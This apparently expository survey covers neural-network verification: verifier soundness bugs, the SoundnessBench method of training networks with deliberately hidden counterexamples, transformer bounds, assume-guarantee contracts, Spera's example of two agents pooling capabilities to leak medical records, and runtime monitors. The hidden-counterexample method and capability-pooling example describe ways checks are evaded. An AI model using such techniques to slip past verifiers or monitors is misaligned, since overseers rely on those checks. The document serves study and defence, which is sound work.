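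Albarghouthi reports theorems showing that for any given neural network, there is another that closely matches it and for which even interval bounds work well. These theorems resemble the universal approximation theorem, which states that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. However, the construction probably produces an exponentially large network.

### Testing verifiers for false proofs

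When a tool wrongly claims a proof, the contest can detect the mistake only if another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023 in which the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision-transformer benchmark, and no competitor could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an outside solver.

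Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks whose counterexamples they already knew. Around each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to give a wrong label there and the right label at every other point that an attack could find. Because these goals conflict, they required the wrong label's score to exceed the right label's by only a small margin, which made the counterexample less conspicuous. They also kept training against the attacks of the previous 300 rounds, so that learning to resist a new attack didn't make the network vulnerable to an old one again.

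They then ran much stronger attacks, with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every counterexample the attacks found. That left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In one network, each input could change by up to 0.5, but a change of 0.00026 was enough, on average, to turn a hidden counterexample back into a correct answer.

Any reported proof of one of these 206 properties is false, and three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested reported such proofs. When splitting on units, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly reported proofs of all nine properties of a network with nine hidden counterexamples. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported proofs of all ten properties of another network and 19 of 20 properties of two vision transformers. PyRAT reported no false proofs, but it could not handle the transformers. No verifier reported a false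 proof on the 16 plain ReLU networks without pooling layers.

The results for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library both tools use to compute bounds. Some image networks have a layer that replaces each small patch of the picture with its average. The library's calculation was correct only when these patches lay side by side, without overlaps or gaps. Otherwise, it gave wrong bounds without warning. Before the developers fixed the bug, a user who ran both tools as a cross-check would have found that they agreed, because both relied on the same faulty code.

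The methods in these tools are sound in theory, and the failures came from the tools' code. The 2026 contest included 60 new problems, some with hidden counterexamples and some without. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and made its only mistake of the main track on these problems, while Vibecheck found 39 and made no mistakes. Attacks and splitting now uncover most of the counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues' method hides.

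A more general remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof for a separate proof checker. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present such a checker, and prove it sound, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. The checker relies on Farkas' lemma, which states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction.

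The first example in this section shows the idea. Suppose x is at least 0, so y = x. A counterexample would need y ≥ 1.5, but x ≤ 1. Adding these inequalities and substituting y for x gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false. For a large network, the verifier may need a long search to find the right weight for each inequality, but the checker only has to add the weighted inequalities. The contest's organisers hope to eventually require such proofs whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Zhou and colleagues note that proof-producing methods so far work only with particular verifiers.

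### Transformers and language models

Proofs about networks for text began with recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and predate the transformers behind current language models. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) traces the methods from POPQORN, which enclosed the units of recurrent networks between planes, through Cert-RNN, which used zonotopes, to DeepT, a method for transformers.

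Transformers are hard to bound because of attention, the step that computes how much each part of the input should influence the others. Attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and interval arithmetic can bound such products too loosely. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x · x between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative. Attention contains many such products, followed by exponentials and a division.

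The two vision transformers in the contest are simplified, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their designers also replaced a standard step that divides by an input-dependent number with one that is easier to bound. The transformers classify about 60% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The property to be proved is that no change of one brightness level in 255 alters the label. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases in 2026. The designers had already removed pictures for which a basic method finds a proof or an attack finds a counterexample, so the share proved over all pictures could be quite different.

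ACT claimed proofs for all 200. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark cannot confirm it because it contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. Marabou's perfect score in 2023 came from the same benchmark. On another benchmark, ACT gave wrong answers for seven of the eight false properties. A checkable certificate for each of the 200 proofs would establish whether they are correct.

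Verifiers can handle much larger networks, including ones with transformer parts, when the networks have few inputs. One benchmark combines a generator of road images with a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some versions use a vision transformer, but only five numbers control each image. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, eight of them with proofs.

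In the contest's benchmark for text, the tools verify only a network with about 4,000 parameters that classifies sentences, not the language model that encodes them. One version of the network detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another handles medical questions. Each property covers the smallest box around the encodings of a sentence and its rewordings. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, and 662 of the properties were false, although the designers had trained the networks to be robust inside such boxes. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

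Other work proves how well a model performs on average over all its inputs. The simplest way to prove this is to run the model on every input and count the correct answers, which is feasible only for very small tasks. A model that reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and each additional number multiplies that total by 64.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) shortened these proofs by using knowledge of a model's internals. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list. These models mostly work by giving larger numbers more attention and copying the number that gets the most. A proof can therefore bound how much the smaller numbers could interfere, without running the model on every possible list.

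"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. More accurate accounts of how the models work internally led to tighter guarantees, and shorter proofs seemed to require more of this understanding. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that nobody could explain. Each unexplained part contributes a small error, and because a proof has to assume the worst about all of them at once, the errors add up from step to step.

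In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to small networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. These networks have one hidden layer and are not transformers. For both tasks, a few lines of ordinary code define the right answer exactly.

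A deployed language model lacks nearly everything that made these proofs possible. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than two million times as many as the vision transformers in the contest. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 items. Researchers have no complete account of such a model's internals that could shorten the proof, and for most of its tasks nobody can write down which answers are correct. Work on bounds for this type of model continues. One recent paper, *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), is presented in its subtitle as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Even if its bounds were tight, they would apply only to properties that somebody can state exactly, such as a model's yes-or-no answer staying the same when a word is replaced with a listed synonym.

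## When proofs about parts give a proof about the whole

Verifiers can prove narrow properties of a vision model, but a carmaker wants a proof about the whole car. Engineers usually build such a proof from separate proofs about the parts. This method relies on compositionality, the principle that what a system does follows from what its parts do and how they fit together.

Whether a property carries over from the parts to the whole depends on the property. Suppose two programs each provably use at most 60% of a computer's memory. Neither can run out of memory alone, but they can when they run together. The two proofs still show that the pair needs at most 120% of the memory, so a computer with 20% more would be enough.

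### The assume-guarantee rule

Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving each part under stated assumptions about the others, then combining the proofs. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, apply it to systems that contain neural networks. In its simplest form, the rule concerns two parts, M₁ and M₂, a property P of the whole system, and an assumption A:

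- if A is true, M₁ makes P true;
- M₂ makes A true;
- therefore M₁ and M₂ together make P true.

For the braking car, let P be the statement that the car always stays more than five metres from an obstacle. M₁ consists of the control code and the car's brakes and wheels, and M₂ is the vision model. Suppose the obstacle stands still, the car never exceeds 20 metres per second, and full braking takes effect at once and slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. The camera takes ten pictures a second, and the control code brakes fully whenever the vision model reports an obstacle. Let A be the statement that the model reports an obstacle in every picture taken 32 metres or less from an obstacle.

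The proof that A leads to P is short. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops within 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. It travels at most 2 metres between pictures, so if it starts more than 32 metres from the obstacle, it is still more than 30 metres away when the camera takes its first picture within 32 metres. By A, the model reports the obstacle in that picture and every later one, so the car brakes until it stops, more than 5 metres from the obstacle. False alarms don't affect the proof, because braking early only leaves more room.

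Nobody can prove that the vision model makes A true, because nobody can define the set of all pictures of obstacles, and proofs of local robustness are far too weak to establish A. The assume-guarantee rule is still valid for a system with a learned component, but the engineers lack one of the two proofs it needs. Their proof about the control code remains useful because it shows exactly what the vision model has to do, and it still holds if they replace the model.

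Engineers can also work out the least they need from a missing part. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) does this with an operation called the quotient, which takes the requirement for the whole system and the guarantee of the known part and returns the least demanding requirement for the missing part. In the braking car, A is stricter than necessary because a slow car needs less warning. At 10 metres per second, the car stops within 6.25 metres and travels 1 metre between pictures. The model therefore only has to report obstacles within 12.25 metres, which is easier to achieve but no easier to define.

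The car's feedback loop creates another difficulty. Suppose that the model's reports are reliable only below 20 metres per second, because faster driving blurs the pictures, and that the control code keeps the speed below 20 only while the reports are right. Each guarantee assumes the other, and both could fail together, so we can't simply conclude that both hold. Păsăreanu and colleagues explain that sound rules for circular assumptions rely on induction, for example over time. If the car starts slowly, the first report is right. The control code then keeps the speed below 20 until the next picture, so the next report is also right, and so on. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular assumptions for groups of learning agents, letting each agent rely on all the others to meet their obligations.

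### Contracts for learned components

In engineering, a contract is an assumption paired with a guarantee. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. A part meets the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For example, a sensor that is accurate in all weather can replace one that only has to be accurate in dry weather, and every proof that used the old contract still holds.

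Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds of the network reporting "red". To get a contract for the network, they group training examples that lie close together and share a label. Each group defines a region with a centre and a radius, and a verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label everywhere in the region. The proved regions together form the network's contract.

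The region method produced 177 proven regions for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known answers. In 125 of these regions, the verifier proved that the network always gives the right advice. In the other 52, it could only rule out particular wrong answers. That can be enough for some purposes, such as showing that a car never makes the dangerous mistake of reading a red light as green, even if it might read green as yellow, which is only a nuisance.

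For the traffic light, the two contracts imply the property only if the regions contain every picture of a red light the camera could take. Regions around training pictures are very unlikely to. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is conditional, and suggest adding a guard that detects inputs outside the regions and switches the system to a safe fallback. With the guard, the proof works if the fallback is in fact safe. But if most real pictures fall outside the regions, the car will spend most of its time in the fallback. This is less of a problem for a network with five inputs than for one that reads a camera picture.

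Another approach is to design the system so that it needs no guarantee from the learned component. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a machine-learning model, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and laser are both within a metre of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the camera is.

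Both conditions were met in 35% of the simulated situations, where the distance estimate needed no testing. Vin and colleagues spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. They also wrote a machine-checked proof that the control code brakes when the measured distance is too short. After eight hours of simulation, they combined these results to show with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the system as a single unit for the same time gave a lower bound of only 91.55%, which the combined approach exceeded within 15 minutes.

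These numbers are lower bounds, so the car's actual safety may be much higher. They also depend on assumed guarantees for the radar, laser, speedometer and brakes. The simulation produced camera readings by adding a little random noise to the true distance, so the example doesn't show how a real vision network would perform in the untested conditions.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* points out that a contract also gives no measure of safety when a part fails to meet it. The paper instead measures how often the network is wrong and calculates the effect on the whole system. Boeing's TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of a taxiway, got the heading right for 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones. Combining these error patterns with a model of the controller and aircraft gave a probability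 of at most 3.0% in bright light, and 55.1% in the dark, that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during 40 steps. Pooling the bright and dark pictures gave 30.7%, which is far from the figure for either condition.

Such results can be chained. Suppose an aircraft that starts a stretch of taxiway in any permitted condition has a probability of at most ε of failing on that stretch, and that if it gets through, it starts the next stretch in a permitted condition. Then the probability of failing somewhere in k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 1%, the bound for 50 stretches is 39.5%.

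Two parts can each meet their contracts and still not work together correctly if they interpret a message differently. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are not enough unless the interfaces preserve the meanings the contracts depend on. For example, one part might report the distance to an obstacle from the camera, while another reads it as the distance from the front bumper. Each part could have a valid proof, and the car would still stop a metre or two too far forward.

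Guarantees can also be hard to combine because they are of different kinds. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) tried to combine a guarantee for a fine-tuned language model with one for a system that retrieves documents for it, but this did not work. Guo explains that the first guarantee holds on average over data like the training data, whereas the second applies to individual queries and assumes a fixed model. Fine-tuning can change which documents the system retrieves, so it can undermine the second guarantee. Even when both hold, the simplest valid method is to add their failure probabilities, which gives a weak bound.

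### Boiten's argument

Boiten worked on formal methods for twenty years, and his 2024 essay for BCS, a British professional body for computing, argues that large neural networks rule out this whole approach. The argument has three steps:

1. A network's behaviour is emergent. Each unit follows an exact formula, but neither the formulas nor the connections do much to explain what the network as a whole does.
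2. The network therefore has no internal structure that relates to its function. Engineers cannot develop it or reuse it as a component, with a verification result that other people can rely on.
3. This leaves only testing of the complete system, which can never cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

The claim about emergence is too strong in general, because verifiers prove properties of whole networks from their formulas and connections. It does hold for many questions people care about. For example, nobody can tell from a vision model's weights whether it will recognise a pedestrian in fog.

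Emergence does not imply a lack of reusable results. The assume-guarantee rule can use a proved statement about what a part does even if nobody understands how the part does it. The ACAS Xu proofs establish such statements for networks whose inner workings remain obscure. Developers also reuse networks all the time, as the braking car's engineers did when they downloaded their vision model. These networks usually come without a guarantee, however, and Boiten is right about current practice on that point.

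There are also alternatives to testing the complete system. Vin and colleagues combined proofs, assumed guarantees and tests, and their proofs about the control code and the median would still hold if the camera model changed. But Boiten is right that retraining a network to fix one mistake can introduce others anywhere, so any guarantee about the network itself has to be established again.

In his conclusion, Boiten also accepts learned components in limited roles where the rest of the system can reliably detect and handle their mistakes, and for tasks such as weather forecasting where nobody expected certainty. The camera in the braking system has such a limited role whenever the radar and laser guarantees apply.

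### A guarantee that travels with the model

Shared models already come with some information, but it rarely concerns what they do. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) explains that a digital signature lets users check that they have the file the publisher released, but does not cover the compressed versions that many people run. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) notes that users of pre-trained models get no guarantee that the models were trained properly, and proposes certificates that anyone could check.

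*BlockCert* (2025) attaches a certificate to an extracted copy of one transformer block. The certificate records fingerprints of the files and measurements of how closely the copy matches the original, and a small program can recompute both. The measurements come from a chosen set of prompts, so recomputing them confirms the results only for those prompts.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) comes much closer to what Boiten considers impossible. Mohsenvand trained a small add-on that makes Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small pre-trained model that handles pictures and text, do arithmetic the way people do it on paper. At each step, the model receives a picture of only three cells of the page and outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary code writes the digit down and gives the model a picture of the next cells.

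In column addition, each of the two digit cells can hold one of ten digits or be blank, and the carry has two possible values, which gives 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible pictures. All the procedures together, including multiplication and division, have 2,446. Mohsenvand ran the model on all of them, and it was right each time. Since nothing outside the picture passes from one step to the next, this proves by induction that the model is right on sums of any length. If every step so far has been right, the next picture is one of the 2,446, so the next step is right too.

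The guarantee carries over to new users because they can repeat the whole check, which took three and a half minutes on a laptop. The check also records how far the right answer's score is ahead of the runner-up's. The smallest lead was 3.02, so the answers cannot change as long as different hardware alters each score by less than 1.51. Compression can alter scores far more. In an early version of the add-on, storing each weight in four bits turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9.

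Other programs can call the certified procedures. Mohsenvand proves that an algebra program that does so can give a wrong answer only if a procedure computes the wrong function, the program passes it the wrong numbers, or the program combines the results wrongly. The certificate rules out the first error. Ordinary code handles the other two steps. Mohsenvand has not formally verified this code, but it checks each answer before returning it. On 220 long sums and products, the system made no mistakes, and the best of ten other models, GPT-6.1 Sol, made three. GPT-6.1 Sol's score is also excellent, but a high test score doesn't guarantee that the model will solve the next problem correctly.

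This disproves the claim that a pre-trained network can never have a reusable verification result. The result does not help the carmaker much, because it depends on arithmetic having a complete specification and few possible inputs at each step. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is enough once each step can read the earlier ones, as happens when a language model writes out its reasoning. This limits only testing, so a proof that uses the model's weights could still succeed.

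### How errors grow along a chain

Some guarantees are numerical, such as "the output is within 0.01 of the correct value". When one part passes its output to another, the second part adds its own error and may also amplify the error it receives.

Suppose that each stage adds an error of at most d, and that changing a stage's input by some amount changes its correct output by at most L times as much. If e is the error after one stage, the error after the next is at most Le + d. Starting with an exact input, the bounds are d, then d + Ld, then d + Ld + L²d, and so on. After k stages, the error is at most

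d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = d(L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or kd if L is exactly 1. With d = 0.01, the amplification L makes an enormous difference:

| Stages | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.0175 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.0194 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10,486 |

Five stages that are each accurate to within 0.01 can produce an error as large as 0.31 if each doubles the error it receives. The error reaches 0.31, for example, when every stage should double its input but also adds 0.01. Usually some errors partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on that without further information.

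In a control loop, every cycle is another stage. If L is 1.01, the bound after 1,000 cycles is about 21,000. If L is 0.99, the bound never exceeds 1. This is why engineers design controllers that shrink errors, such as one that steers a car back towards the middle of its lane.

The formula is useless for a part that makes a yes-or-no decision. An arbitrarily small change in its input can switch the output from "clear" to "obstacle", so no finite L applies. Safety margins can deal with this problem, because the braking proof requires only that the model has switched by 32 metres, not that it switches at an exact distance.

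### Feature interactions

Unexpected combinations are an old problem in ordinary software. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a telephone with call forwarding and call waiting. Both features respond to a call that arrives when the line is busy, one by sending it elsewhere and the other by alerting the person on the phone. Each works alone, but together they conflict, which engineers call a feature interaction. In assume-guarantee terms, each feature depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else will handle the call.

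Parts can also interact through the physical world. A smart home may have a heater, a ceiling fan and automatic windows, each with its own controller. The fan can blow the heater's warm air out of an open window. An engineer would need to model the airflow in that house to specify exactly how each device affects the temperature. Kästner and colleagues quote Michael Jackson, a researcher on software requirements, as saying that "the physical world has no compositionality".

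Engineers often look for interactions by inspecting parts in pairs. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo contained 18 learned models in the version that Kästner and colleagues describe. A team could inspect all 153 pairs of these models, but there are 262,125 groups of two or more. Checking only the pairs would miss a problem that arises only when three models interact.

Some remedies don't require anyone to foresee every interaction between parts. One is isolation. Android, for instance, stops apps from reading each other's files. Another is a fixed rule for resolving conflicts. If several parts of a self-driving car propose different speeds, the car can always choose the lowest. Where driving more slowly is always at least as safe, it is simple to prove that the chosen speed is safe if at least one part proposes a safe speed. The proof also covers parts that nobody has written yet. It fails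 where slowing down is dangerous, as on a fast motorway.

Kästner and colleagues argue that software made of learned components has the same problem more severely. In the captioning experiment, for example, correcting one part made some captions worse. They also point out that imperfect divisions into parts work well most of the time, which is reassuring to an engineer but does not prove that the whole system is correct.

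### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, formalizes the problem for AI agents that use tools. The model consists of a list of capabilities, some of them forbidden, and a list of rules by which certain capabilities together provide another. An agent is safe if it cannot reach a forbidden capability by applying the rules to the capabilities it already has.

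The counterexample needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. Its only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together provide f. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but if they pool their capabilities, they can reach f. For instance, u₁ could be reading confidential medical records, u₂ sending email to anyone, and f leaking the records.

The theorem is correct but, as Spera concedes, "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have long known that facts can together support conclusions that none of them supports alone, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine harmless-looking permissions. Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent filing on the paper's methods. That is a reason to look carefully at the paper's claims of practical importance, though it doesn't affect the proof.

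To see how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 traces of multi-step tool use from two public datasets. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more capabilities jointly (47.4% in the first dataset and 36.5% in the second). Most joint dependencies are harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so these percentages don't measure how often combinations are unsafe. For the first dataset, the count relied on an automatic rule to identify dependencies, which Spera checked by hand on a tenth of the traces. Tests on two further datasets were still pending.

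Spera concludes that checking agents separately can never guarantee that a system is safe, however well people design the agents. This is true if the check ignores what the other agents might contribute. But the check on the agent with u₁ shows only that it cannot reach f unless something else supplies u₂. The other agent does supply u₂, which violates that assumption, so the assume-guarantee rule does not apply to the pair and the counterexample doesn't contradict it. A stronger contract, such as one that forbids the first agent from passing medical records to any other agent, could make the pair safe.

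Spera's paper also gives a fast way to prove the combined system safe. The method pools all the agents' capabilities, adds the result of every rule whose conditions the pool meets, and repeats until nothing new appears. The system is safe exactly when the final pool contains nothing forbidden. For n capabilities and m rules with at most k conditions each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. With 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules of up to five conditions, that is about 51,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

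An unsafe set of capabilities is minimal if removing any one of them would make it safe. Spera also states that deciding whether a given unsafe set is minimal is coNP-complete, and so probably intractable. That cannot be right unless P equals NP, because running the fast check once on the whole set and once with each capability removed answers the question. Listing every minimal unsafe set can take exponentially long, but only because there can be exponentially many of them.

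The main difficulty is writing down the rules. The check is reliable only if the lists of capabilities and rules are both complete, and nobody can be sure that either is complete for an agent built on a language model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) similarly argues that classical contract methods do not transfer directly to such agents, because people instruct them in ordinary language and their behaviour varies from run to run.

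A contract is easier to write for an agent's actions than for its reasoning. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Software can check this while the agent works, using the record of the agent's tool calls.

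*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) moves the proof from the agent to its tools. Engineers prove a guarantee for each module that the tools operate on, and a theorem combines these into a guarantee for the whole system that holds whatever the agent requests. The proof for each tool must also cover the modules the tool isn't supposed to touch, where feature interactions would otherwise appear. The system must isolate the agent so it can't bypass the tools. For example, if the payment code refuses any refund above a limit, no request from the agent can break that limit, but the agent may still give the wrong customer a refund within it.

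## Statistical guarantees and components that fail together

Even if nobody can prove that the vision model is right about every picture, the carmaker's engineers can measure how often it is wrong. They collect pictures, check the model's answers, and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate. This limit is a mathematical guarantee, but it allows some failures, and there is a small chance that it is too low because the collected pictures happened to include unusually few that the model gets wrong.

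### The rule of three

Suppose the model fails on each picture with an unknown probability p. The engineers test it on n pictures, which they choose independently and at random from the conditions where the car will drive. The probability that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p grows. To find a limit, we look for the p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

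(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), so pn is about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0. The limit is therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, engineers who run n tests without a failure can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 1% for 300 tests and 0.1% for 3,000. If one of the n tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of 3/n or more will pass all n tests at most 5% of the time. This protection disappears if a supplier keeps testing new models until one passes. Suppose a supplier trains 20 models that all fail at a rate of 3/n, tests each on n new pictures, and sells the first one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

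### A billion hours without a failure

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the traditional requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for a mission of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, engineers need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years, to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

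Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation and then looked for ways to shorten the testing. Testing many copies at once helps, but if the probability of failure in ten hours is 10^−9, even 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. They add that budgets rarely allow testing more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

That last point doesn't apply to software in a popular car. If a million cars each drive an hour a day without a failure, they accumulate three billion hours in about eight years. A widely shared component can therefore build up evidence that a rare one never will. But the evidence comes from customers who have already taken the risk, and the count starts again whenever the carmaker updates the model.

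Faster testing helps only if the system receives few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing to meet Butler and Finelli's target. A flight controller gets ten or more inputs a second, so it needs at least 1.1 million years.

Engineers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The trend suggested that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. (It is a coincidence that this matches the earlier figure.)

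These numbers rule out statistical evidence only for very strict targets. For a target of one failure in 10,000 uses, for example, 30,000 failure-free tests are enough. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### When use differs from the tests

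The limit applies only if the car encounters the same mix of pictures as the engineers tested. It doesn't cover snow if they tested in summer, or pictures designed to fool the model. The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, but neighbouring pictures show almost the same scene, so they amount to far fewer than 36,000 independent tests.

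Mathematics can allow for some difference between testing and use. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, prove a bound of the form

risk in use ≤ risk in testing + ρL.

Risk is the average of a penalty between 0 and 1. The number ρ limits how far the inputs have shifted, measured as the average distance the test inputs would have to move to match the inputs in use. L limits how much the penalty can change when an input moves by one unit, and a verifier can calculate a safe value for L from the network's weights. If the risk in testing is 0.001, ρ is 0.01 and L is 5, the risk in use is at most 0.001 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.051, so this small shift makes the guarantee 51 times weaker.

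Gokavarapu and colleagues call their assumptions "the price of certifiability", and these assumptions are hard to meet for a camera. The right answer for any given picture must stay the same, which is reasonable. The penalty must change gradually with the network's output, so a simple count of right and wrong answers doesn't qualify. Someone also has to supply ρ, but they can't measure the distance to winter pictures they haven't collected.

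### Guarantees for a network with a monitor

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude that engineers should aim for statistical guarantees. They write such a guarantee as

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where err is the true error rate, ε is the claimed limit, and δ is the chance that the samples were misleading. In the rule of three, ε is 3/n and δ is 0.05.

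They consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee that no failures will occur, because nobody can fully describe the environment. This argument is convincing for city traffic, but not for every learned component, since Mohsenvand's arithmetic model answered correctly for every picture it could receive.

People find failures in networks so easily that Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a network to be safe enough alone, so they propose running it with a monitor. To build the monitor, engineers record the network's internal values for many inputs with known answers, group similar cases, and draw a box around each group. The monitor accepts the network's answer to a new input if the input's internal values fall in a box where the network answered correctly, and rejects it if they fall in a box where the network was wrong. A monitor that rejected everything would be safe but useless, so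 engineers also need to know how many answers it accepts.

The plan requires two statistical guarantees, one for the error rate inside each box and one for how often future inputs will fall inside the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two to future work.

### Dividing an error budget

The simplest way to combine statistical guarantees is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If two parts fail 1% and 2% of the time, the probability that at least one fails is at most 3%. The sum may be too high because it double-counts cases where both parts fail. The bound holds even if the failures are not independent.

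The union bound gives a crude guarantee for the monitor. Suppose the monitor has 1,000 positive boxes, and the engineers want 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% in every box. They can set δ to 0.05/1,000 for each box. Each box then needs nearly 1,000 new test inputs without an error, or almost a million in total.

Testing the network and monitor together would take only 300 accepted inputs to establish the same limit on the overall error rate. But the guarantee that requires more inputs still holds if some boxes become more common in use than in testing, as long as the inputs within each box stay similar.

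*Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) uses the union bound to construct programs automatically. One example program counts the people in a list of photographs. A network gives each photograph a score for containing a person, and the program counts those that reach a minimum score. A search algorithm finds this structure but leaves the minimum score blank. A second algorithm then uses labelled photographs to set the minimum low enough that the program rarely misses anyone.

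This is always possible, because the program can report a person in every photograph. The guarantee therefore holds even with a bad network, but the program then raises many false alarms.

Suppose each list has at most N photographs and the program may undercount in at most a fraction ε of lists. Bastani allows each photograph an error rate of ε/N and also divides δ by N. If ε and δ are both 5% and N is 20, both become 0.25% for each photograph. For a score fixed in advance, that takes about 2,400 test photographs of people without a miss, compared with about 60 if the program handled only one photograph.

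The wording of the guarantee also matters. If 1% of photographs contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone is right 99% of the time but misses every person. Bastani lets the user choose whether the error limit applies to all photographs or only to those with people in them.

### Why a second version does not square the failure rate

When every part of a system has to work, adding the parts' failure probabilities gives an upper limit on the system's failure probability. When one part backs up another, engineers hope to multiply the probabilities instead. Suppose a car has two vision models and brakes if either reports an obstacle. If each model misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss only one obstacle in a million. Without independence, the only guarantee is that both miss an obstacle no more often than the better model does alone, which here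 is one in 1,000.

Butler and Finelli show how much depends on the assumption that failures are independent. Three versions of a program run once a second, the majority decides the output, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that the majority fails during an hour is about 10^−8. If they aren't, it could be anything from zero to a crude upper limit of about 1%.

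Testing cannot establish independence at this level either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10^−10 per hour, about 300 times too low.

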